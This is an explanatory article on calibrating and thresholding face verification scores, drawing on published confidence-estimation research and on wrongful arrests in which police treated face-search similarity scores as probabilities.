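| Setting | Refer cosines between | Decision at a cosine of 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 pairs genuine | 0.25 and 0.35 | Match |
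| Half the pairs genuine | 0.32 and 0.42 | Refer |
| 1 pair in 1,000 genuine | 0.42 and 0.51 | No match |

In the middle row, the operator refers only about one pair in 700, because this system separates genuine and impostor pairs so well.

The limits of 0.1 and 0.99 work only if the output is calibrated at those values. If just 90 per cent of the pairs with an output of 0.99 match, accepting one carries an average loss of 10, ten times the loss from referring it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows more generally that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the probabilities are inaccurate.

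Calibration matters less away from the limits. With equal costs and c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An operator can also skip the probabilities and choose the two score thresholds that give the lowest measured total cost on labelled pairs, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes. If the base rate in those pairs differs from the base rate at the place of use, the operator must reweight them.

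### Confidence measures for face decisions

Researchers have also built confidence measures for face verification, usually starting from the distance between the score and the threshold. *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition* (Huber, Terhörst and colleagues, 2022) uses this distance as its baseline and warns that it may work poorly when the threshold is set for a low false match rate.

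In the bell-curve system, a threshold of 0.475 gives a false match rate of about one in a million. A pair that scores exactly 0.475 has a likelihood ratio of e^(70 × 0.125), or about 6,300, so if half the pairs are genuine, the probability of a match is 99.98 per cent. Yet the pair's distance from the threshold is zero, which would make it as doubtful as possible by that measure. A score near the threshold means a roughly even chance of a match only if the threshold is close to the score at which a match and a non-match are equally likely.

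Huber and colleagues add information about how stable the score is. They run each photograph through the network 100 times, each time with a different random set of units switched off (a technique called dropout), and record how much each number in the embedding varies. For embeddings x and y of length 1, the uncertainty of the cosine is then

Δ = √(Σ yᵢ² Δxᵢ² + Σ xᵢ² Δyᵢ²),

where Δxᵢ and Δyᵢ are the standard deviations. If every number varies by 0.02, Δ is 0.028, so a cosine of 0.42 would be uncertain by about 0.03. The formula treats the numbers in an embedding as independent, which Huber and colleagues adopt as a simplification.

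To get from the score to the decision, they replace the sharp threshold with a sigmoid centred on it. The sigmoid is steepest at the threshold, so an unstable score lowers the confidence most there. They choose its steepness by hand, as 2 or 5 depending on the network, so its value isn't a match probability.

They tested the measure by removing the least confident pairs and checking whether the share of missed matches fell, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The measure did slightly better than distance from the threshold on Adience, a set of 26,000 photographs of varying quality, and its advantage was larger on XQLFW, which includes artificially degraded pictures. This test checks only whether the confidences are in the right order.

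Neto and colleagues checked whether the confidence values matched actual accuracy. Distance from the threshold had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 17 to 44 per cent. The dropout-based measure did much better on average, with an ECE of 0.9 to 4.4 per cent on the one network where they could apply it, but its worst bins were off by 49 to 91 percentage points. They also tested a method that takes its confidence from the system's error rate at the threshold nearest to the score. It was strongly overconfident, with an ECE above 25 per cent in 19 of 20 tests.

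Angular Scaling Calibration, the method in *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification*, starts with a confidence of 0.5 at the threshold τ and raises it in a straight line to 1 at either end of the cosine scale:

confidence = ½ + ½(s − τ)/(1 − τ) for a match,

confidence = ½ + ½(τ − s)/(1 + τ) for a non-match.

These confidence values are far too low for a good network. In the bell-curve system with a threshold of 0.4, a typical impostor pair with a cosine of 0 gets 0.64 and a typical genuine pair with a cosine of 0.7 gets 0.75, although the system is almost never wrong about such pairs. Confidence was also too low on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), where a 101-layer ArcFace network was right 99.55 per cent of the time but had an average confidence of 70.65 per cent. The method then uses its two fitted numbers to stretch and shift the angle between the embeddings, and applies the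 same formula to the adjusted cosine and threshold. This lowered the ECE from 28.48 to 0.78 per cent. Isotonic regression reached 0.16 per cent on the same network.

These low figures are little evidence that the confidence is accurate for doubtful pairs. A system that reported 99.55 per cent confidence in every decision would have an ECE near zero on LFW. The problem is worse on IJB-C, because only 19,557 of the 15.7 million pairs (0.12 per cent) are genuine. The method's best ECE there was 0.45 per cent, and completely wrong confidence on every genuine pair would add at most 0.12 percentage points to the ECE.

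Knoche and Rigoll's C-Score is closer to ordinary calibration. They sort cosine distances into 400 bins, compute the share of genuine pairs in each, and fit a four-parameter sigmoid-shaped curve to these shares. The C-Score is the curve's value c for a declared match and 1 − c for a declared non-match. It is meant to run from 0.5 to 1, which requires the curve to cross 0.5 at the decision threshold. The curve roughly does this when the threshold maximises accuracy, as theirs does, but not when an operator sets it for a very low false match rate. Knoche and Rigoll fitted the curve using the benchmark's own labels, and they say that a deployed system would need a separate validation set.

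### Refusing to answer

Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025), in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, tested referrals on a network that sorts gene-therapy viruses into three types by their cargo. They first calibrated the outputs, which barely changed the accuracy (from 83.2 to 83.5 per cent). They then measured how far each output was from complete certainty and referred the cases beyond a set limit, which they call the "neutral zone". The 34.5 per cent of cases referred contained 72.5 per cent of the errors. The error rate was 6.9 per cent among the cases the network still decided, compared with 16.8 per cent for all cases before calibration.

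Random referrals would have caught only 34.5 per cent of the errors, so the outputs showed where the network was likely to fail. But about two-thirds of the answers sent to reviewers would still have been correct. For a yes-or-no decision, the measure depends only on how far the output is from 0.5, so it gives both kinds of error equal weight. A border post would need separate limits for matches and non-matches.

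*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) requires a statistical guarantee on the error rate. It counts the errors among accepted cases in a calibration set, computes an upper bound on the true error rate, and accepts as many cases as it can while keeping the bound under a target. Because it chooses among 315 possible rules, each bound has to be stricter than it would be for a single rule. With no errors in n accepted cases, the bound is about 8.7/n instead of the 3/n given earlier.

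Gogulapati tried this on small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was right 92.9 per cent of the time. With a target of 5 per cent and 1,000 calibration images, the best rule accepted 84.8 per cent of the test images, and the network misclassified 2.05 per cent of those. The rule used only the network's ten output probabilities.

The guarantee requires many more accepted cases at the error rates that face systems need. A target of 5 per cent takes at least 171 accepted cases without an error, while a target of one wrong match in 100,000 would take about 875,000. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same population as the calibration set.

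### Hard pairs and unfamiliar pictures

A middling output can have two different causes. The photographs may be sharp but show identical twins or close lookalikes, so even a network that has learned faces well can't tell whether they show one person. Or the photographs may be so blurred, dark or unusual that the network has no sound basis for any answer. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it lies in the data, as with the twins, and epistemic when it comes from what the model hasn't learned, as with unusual pictures. Blur can involve both, since it destroys information and may also be rare in the training data.

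The output doesn't distinguish pairs with a blurred photograph from pairs that could be twins. If half of the pairs in each group match, 0.5 is a calibrated output for both. But a border guard should respond to them differently. A new photograph may be enough when the first is blurred, while telling twins apart takes other evidence, such as a fingerprint.

A referral rule based on the output also misses unfamiliar inputs with extreme outputs. *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification* warns that two very blurred images can have a high similarity score, and therefore high confidence, because the calibration map uses only the score. NIST's tests have shown that tiny images of different people can also score highly.

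### ReLU networks far from their training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always extremely confident about inputs that are far enough from their training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and in each region the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

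Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Since there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the logit follows a straight line,

z = uα + a,

where u and a are fixed numbers. Unless u happens to be 0, the logit goes to plus or minus infinity and the sigmoid output goes to 1 or 0. With u = 0.5 and a = −1, for example, the output is 0.98 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 20. Temperature scaling only makes the line less steep, so the output still reaches any level of confidence further out. A reject option doesn't catch these inputs either, because their outputs aren't middling.

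The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so multiplying an image by 1,000 doesn't give a valid image. The theorem also doesn't apply to a twin network that scales its embeddings to length 1, because the differences between the embeddings, and so the logit, are bounded. But a bounded logit can still be large enough to give an output of 0.9999.

Hein and colleagues found that the problem also occurs with valid images. They trained a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95 per cent on new photographs of the same kind, 80 per cent on pictures of house numbers and 83 per cent on noise. The drop was too small to be useful, since a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the animal and vehicle photographs also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers. When they searched near the noise images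 for patterns that maximised confidence, the average rose to almost 100 per cent.

Hein and colleagues then retrained the network to give equal probabilities to all categories on noise and on the nearby patterns that made it most confident. Confidence on house numbers fell from 80 to 26 per cent, with no loss of accuracy, but on photographs from a different set of 100 categories it stayed at 76 per cent. They observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the new images resemble the training images. This is discouraging for face verification, where most unfamiliar inputs are still faces.

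### Ensembles, feature distance and image quality

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, and their disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar input. Five networks might all give a pair of twins between 0.45 and 0.55. For a badly blurred pair they might give 0.02, 0.10, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.97. The averages are almost the same, but the wide spread for the blurred pair shows that its score depends on chance differences in training. Huber and colleagues use dropout runs to look for the same instability with less computation. Both methods can miss a mistake that all the networks share, which is likely if they learned from the same photographs.

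Another approach measures how far an input's embedding lies from those of familiar examples. Gogulapati added a simple version, the distance to the average embedding of the predicted category, to the rules above, and calculated how often each measure ranked a wrongly classified image as less reliable than a correctly classified one. The figure was 92 per cent for the network's highest output probability and 82 per cent for distance alone. With 1,000 calibration images, adding distance to the output-based measures lowered the share of accepted images to 80.6 per cent, and with only 250 the combination couldn't meet the 5 per cent target. Distance is therefore a poor replacement for the output on ordinary errors, though the test used only clean, familiar images and so doesn't show how well distance detects unfamiliar ones.

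Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026) point out in *TransFIRA+* that a face verification network may recognise a blurred face but not a clear one. They therefore define image quality by the network's own embeddings, not by how the image looks to people. For each training image, they compute the cosine between its embedding and the average embedding of the right person, then subtract its highest cosine with anyone else's average. A negative result means that the image's embedding is closer to somebody else's average. They train a second network to predict these values from a new image alone.

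The BRIAR dataset contains long-range surveillance footage with many frames per person. With an ArcFace network and equal weight for every frame, the system accepted 8.5 per cent of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. Dropping frames with a negative prediction and giving more weight to the better ones raised this to 59.8 per cent.

A network trained on BRIAR surveillance footage did better still, accepting 75 per cent of genuine pairs with equal weights and no filter. On IJB-C the order was reversed. That network accepted 24 per cent, while the one trained on web photographs accepted 79 per cent. The two networks also used different training losses, but the reversal suggests that familiarity with the type of image matters a great deal. A quality measure made for one network may therefore be wrong for another.

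Quality alone isn't enough for a single comparison either, because a sharp photograph can belong to a pair that is hard to judge. *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification* combines quality with confidence by lowering the confidence when the embeddings are more uncertain than average. On IJB-C this made the confidence more useful for identifying errors, but it raised the ECE from 0.45 to 1.36 per cent at the recommended setting. An operator who wants both good calibration and better error detection could leave the calibrated probability unchanged and use quality as a separate reason to refer a pair.

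### Why outputs near 0 or 1 are the hardest to check

An extreme output, read as a probability, implies a very low error rate, which takes many pairs to measure. To estimate an error rate to within about 10 per cent of its value, a tester needs roughly 100 pairs at an output of 0.5, 10,000 at 0.99 and a million at 0.9999. Few test sets have that many independent pairs with the same output.

A few unreadable pictures also affect calibration far more at extreme outputs. Suppose one in 1,000 of the pairs with a given output comes from pictures the network can't process reliably, and half of these are impostor pairs. At an output of 0.5, they make no noticeable difference. At 0.9999, only one pair in 10,000 should be an impostor pair, but the unreadable pictures alone add five. A test set of good photographs wouldn't reveal this error.

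Reviewers won't find confident mistakes either if they see only the pairs in the zone of doubt. The operator can also have them check a random sample of the confident decisions, but if one in 10,000 of those is wrong, they will have to check 10,000 pairs on average to find one mistake.

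## How police, courts and examiners read the number

Two face searches in the Jacksonville area of Florida produced scores that were not probabilities. Police treated one, a "93% match", as a near-certain identification. The earlier search gave a man one star and everyone else none, and police charged him too.

### From a search result to a warrant

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Nearly ten months later, police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. The following account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* in Dillon's lawsuit, which gives only one side of the dispute.

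A police officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance video on a computer screen. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images of the suspect to other agencies, and Dillon believes these were the officer's phone photographs. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran the pictures through face recognition software and emailed O'Connell. O'Connell's notes of the email record "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". Dillon alleges that Walters didn't tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored or how poor the pictures were. He also alleges that the email didn't warn that a search result is only a lead.

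O'Connell telephoned Dillon the same day. According to Dillon, he denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and O'Connell replied that he was convinced. In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been busy with other work during the incident. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 per cent sure. Two days later, a search of licence plate readers found no record of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.

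The warrant application repeated the "93% match" from O'Connell's notes and added that the manager had picked the same man. According to the complaint, it left out the licence plate search, Dillon's denial, his scar and the distance to his home. It also left out that the manager had called the suspect a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

The complaint argues that a 93 per cent score measures how close two templates are, not the probability that they show the same person. That is true of similarity scores in general, but it is unclear which system produced this one. The original complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs the FACES database, as a defendant. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* noted that the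 Jacksonville office uses FACES, which runs algorithms by Idemia. The amended complaint, filed in July 2026, drops the Pinellas sheriff and says only that Walters used "an FRT database". Whichever system it was, its score could be a probability only if someone had calibrated it for searches of that database with pictures of that quality, and nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone had.

### One star

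In 2015, undercover detectives in Jacksonville bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they didn't know, and one of them photographed him with a phone. An analyst at the sheriff's office searched FACES with the picture. The software put one star beside the photograph of Willie Lynch and none beside the other candidates. The analyst, who didn't know the maximum number of stars, sent the detectives Lynch's photograph and criminal history. They identified him as the seller, and a jury convicted him.

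The meaning of one star depends on the scale's maximum. It can mean a weak resemblance if the maximum is five stars, but a strong one if the maximum is one. The analyst could tell only that Lynch ranked above the others, and someone ranks first in every search, even when the right person isn't in the database. She therefore had reason to ask what the low score meant before she passed on a name.

Lynch argued on appeal that prosecutors should have given him the other candidates' photographs. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeal court upheld his conviction, partly because he couldn't show that those people looked like him, which would have been hard to show without seeing the photographs. The court also noted that the jurors had compared the photographs of the seller with Lynch.

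Unlike Dillon's case, Lynch's is not an established mistake. The detectives had met the seller face to face, so their identification is some evidence that Lynch was the seller. But they made it after receiving only one man's photograph, together with his criminal record, which is more suggestive than a lineup.

### Eighty-five per cent and two witnesses

The same sheriff's office later investigated the April 2025 sale of a stolen car in a supermarket car park. The seller had given the buyer a fake Georgia identity card. Action News Jax, a local broadcaster, cites court documents as saying that face recognition software matched the evidence "with 85% accuracy" to Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. Accuracy is a property of a system over many comparisons, so a single match can't be 85 per cent accurate. Richardson's wife told the broadcaster that an officer had cited the 85 per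 cent figure as the reason for the charge.

Richardson spent about a month in jail in North Carolina and 50 days in Jacksonville, according to Atlanta Black Star. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. They had told Action News Jax that the match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause, the level of suspicion US police need for an arrest.

Dillon's lawyers argue that two witnesses and a computer are often not three independent sources, and they cite Richardson's case as an example. The software selects a candidate because his face resembles the offender's. Police then put his photograph in a lineup with "fillers", photographs of people who resemble the candidate and so tend to resemble the offender less than he does. A witness who remembers the offender reasonably well will pick the candidate even if he is innocent.

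The effect can be large. Suppose a witness would pick the real offender 80 per cent of the time, an innocent suspect whom police found by other means 10 per cent of the time, and an innocent lookalike found by a face search 60 per cent of the time. If police found the suspect by other means, the witness's choice has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability that the suspect is the offender from 50 to 89 per cent. If a face search found the suspect, the ratio is 1.3 and the probability rises to 57 per cent. These percentages are invented, but according to the complaint, witnesses picked the wrong person from a photo lineup in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the US that followed a face search.

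Jacksonville has had at least one more such case. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that the arrest of "Nick", an innocent 38-year-old man, cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter for a time. The deputy responsible is not on the local list of unreliable officers, according to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026).

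A perfect match score does not guarantee a correct identification. IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest* describes a lawsuit by Jason Killinger, a truck driver whom police in Reno, Nevada, detained at a casino in 2023 after a "100% match". He says he had committed no crime.

### What judges have made of it

The US Supreme Court said in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause can't be expressed as a percentage because it depends on all the circumstances. Still, most judges would presumably accept a real 93 per cent chance of guilt as probable cause, so it matters a great deal if a judge mistakes a similarity score for that probability.

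S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, wrote in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. Meredith found "good reason" to believe that a fuller account of how the detective, Ryan Kilmer, had settled on Osorio would not have led to a warrant.

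The ruling only lets the lawsuit go ahead. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the judge refused him qualified immunity only at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials who haven't broken clearly established law. The newsletter Uniting Now (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* that the search returned two different men, Osorio and the owner of a Facebook profile. If so, at least one of the results was wrong, and the detective needed some other reason to choose between them.

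The principle doesn't settle cases like Richardson's, where police can cite witnesses as corroboration. Such lawsuits can also fail. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed a suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom police had arrested partly because of a face search when she was eight months pregnant.

In a Cleveland murder case, police obtained a warrant to search a suspect's home without telling the judge that they were relying on face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The judge therefore couldn't weigh the face recognition result when deciding whether to issue the warrant. The trial judge excluded the evidence police found, and prosecutors appealed. The ACLU of Ohio notes that Clearview AI, which makes the software, warns users in the search results that the results can't provide a reliable identification.

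### The police case for leads

Police departments defend using a match as a lead, which only has to be worth checking. They rarely defend arrests made on a match alone. Suppose each search returns eight faces, and one search in four includes the offender. No single face is likely to be the offender's, but a detective with no other clue might gladly spend a day checking all eight. Tips from the public are useful for the same reason, even though many are wrong. On this argument, a false match does little harm to an innocent person as long as police check it before making an arrest.

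Written policies generally say that police should not rely on a face search result alone. The Jacksonville Beach police order that applied in Dillon's case calls search results "strictly investigative leads" and tells officers not to act on them alone. The Florence police have a similar rule, according to Osorio's complaint. A model policy for Kentucky police from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a face search does not by itself establish probable cause. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a match as probable cause. After Dillon sued, the Pinellas office said that results are "never 'matches'".

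The *First Amended Complaint* in Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit quotes the city's former police chief, James Craig, as saying that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time. Craig was giving his impression rather than a measured error rate, but his remark shows that a department can use a tool without trusting its first result.

These policies are weak because they require further evidence without saying what counts. The Jacksonville Beach order requires the department's "own identity determination", and Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could easily think a lineup is enough. They also say the order doesn't tell officers to assess the picture, ask for the other candidates or describe the search's limits to a judge. Detroit and Indiana have fixed the most obvious problem by forbidding arrests based only on a face search and a photo lineup.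 Such a rule would have prevented Dillon's arrest unless the police had found other evidence against him, and it might well have prevented Richardson's too.

An error rate can't be calculated from the fifteen known wrongful arrests, because nobody has published how many arrests followed face searches. The true number is also likely to be higher than fifteen, because some wrongful arrests are hard to detect. Dillon had never been to the city, and Osorio could show that he wasn't at the bank, but an innocent person who lives near the crime scene and has no alibi is much harder to clear.

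### What people do with an algorithm's answer

Police policies rely on an officer or examiner to catch the software's mistakes. Experiments suggest that people do this poorly, partly because comparing unfamiliar faces is hard. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a target in lists of similar faces that software had selected from a large passport database. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, though specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

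An earlier answer can also affect a person's judgement. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people. Most labels were right, but in all three experiments, people were less accurate on pairs with a wrong label.

In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin had 376 volunteers rate the similarity of face pairs. Some volunteers first saw a decision that they believed came from a computer or another person, and others saw no decision. Seeing a decision shifted ratings by a full step on the response scale. The shift was the same whether the supposed source was a computer or a person, although the volunteers trusted human ability less.

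The labels changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but not how well they could tell matching from non-matching pairs. Suppose a person's impression of similarity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for impostor pairs and 2 for genuine pairs. Someone who says "match" above 1 is wrong about 16 per cent of each kind of pair. If a "match" label lowers the requirement to 0.5, false matches rise to 31 per cent and missed matches fall to 7 per cent.

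A shift of this kind can be rational. In the example, if both errors are equally bad, it is the right response to a label that is e, or about 2.7, times as likely to appear on a genuine pair as on an impostor pair. A label from a good one-to-one system is much stronger evidence than that. But a face search selects candidates because they look similar, so every wrong candidate comes with the same recommendation as a right one. Automation bias means giving a machine's recommendation more weight than its reliability justifies.

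People can also rely on a machine too little. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2023), Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments in which people saw the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90 per cent of the time. With its help they were considerably more accurate than alone, but still less accurate than the system. They overruled many correct decisions and often accepted wrong ones, even on face pairs that people usually find easy.

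Carragher, Sturman and Hancock found much the same in 2024 with 160 participants and a system that was right 95 per cent of the time. Participants who trusted automation more gained more from the system's help, but the average participant still did worse than the system. Trusting it less would therefore have made them less accurate. The opposite is true for a detective searching a large database with a blurred picture, because the system's matches are then less reliable.

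These experiments don't show how much a figure like "93%" adds to the word "match", because they mainly tested the effect of verdicts and their participants were not deciding whether to arrest anyone. The claim in Dillon's complaint that such a figure gives an "unwarranted aura of scientific certainty" is plausible but remains an allegation. Aggadi and colleagues found overstatement in examiners' verbal phrases too.

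### Would a calibrated probability have helped?

The calibration map would have had to be made for searches and to allow for the possibility that the offender isn't in the database. A map made for one-to-one verification would not have been enough. If half of its calibration pairs were genuine, an output of 0.93 means a likelihood ratio of only about 13, which is very weak evidence when the software has compared the picture with millions of others.

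Suppose the database holds N people, one photograph each, and that before the search they are all equally likely to be the offender. Let q be the probability that the offender is in the database at all, and LRᵢ the likelihood ratio for person i's score. If different people's scores are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(person i is the offender) = (q/N) LRᵢ / [(1 − q) + (q/N) Σ LRⱼ],

where the sum runs over everyone in the database. The term 1 − q stands for the possibility that the offender is somewhere else. The sum brings in the other candidates, whose scores Walters allegedly didn't pass on.

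The table applies the formula to a database of one million people, assuming that everyone ranked below the leading candidates adds almost nothing to the sum.

| Chance that the offender is in the database | Best ratio 1,000,000, no rival | Best ratio 1,000,000, one equal rival | Best ratio 100,000, no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 1% |

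The same face with the same score can thus have a 90 per cent or a 9 per cent probability of being the offender's. Even the lowest ratio in the table is very high for a dim picture taken at an angle. With a ratio of 1,000, no rival and an even chance that the offender is in the database, the probability is about 0.1 per cent.

If the search in Dillon's case was of this kind, an accurate report would have given a small probability, and O'Connell could not have presented it to a judge as near-certainty. This is the best argument that calibration would have prevented the arrest, but it assumes that the developer fitted the calibration map to pictures as bad as the ones Walters had.

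It also assumes that someone knows q. Police could estimate q from solved cases by counting how often the offender was in the database. But face searches help solve cases in which the offender is in the database, so this estimate would be too high. q might also be much lower than average for a tourist town or a crime by a teenager without a driving licence.

A calibrated probability would also have been based only on the photographs. The suspect was reportedly a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Suppose the calibrated probability had been 50 per cent, and that one regular in 100 lives that far from the restaurant, compared with half of the people in the database. The distance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which lowers the probability from 50 to about 2 per cent. According to the complaint, O'Connell knew that the suspect was a regular and that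 Dillon lived far away, but left both facts out of the warrant application.

In Lynch's case, the software gave the match a low score of one star, but the analyst couldn't interpret the scale and sent his name anyway. A result such as "3 per cent, and the offender may not be in the database" would have been much clearer, but a detective under pressure to solve a case might not heed it. Testing this would require an experiment with detectives, using real search results and scores that are sometimes low.
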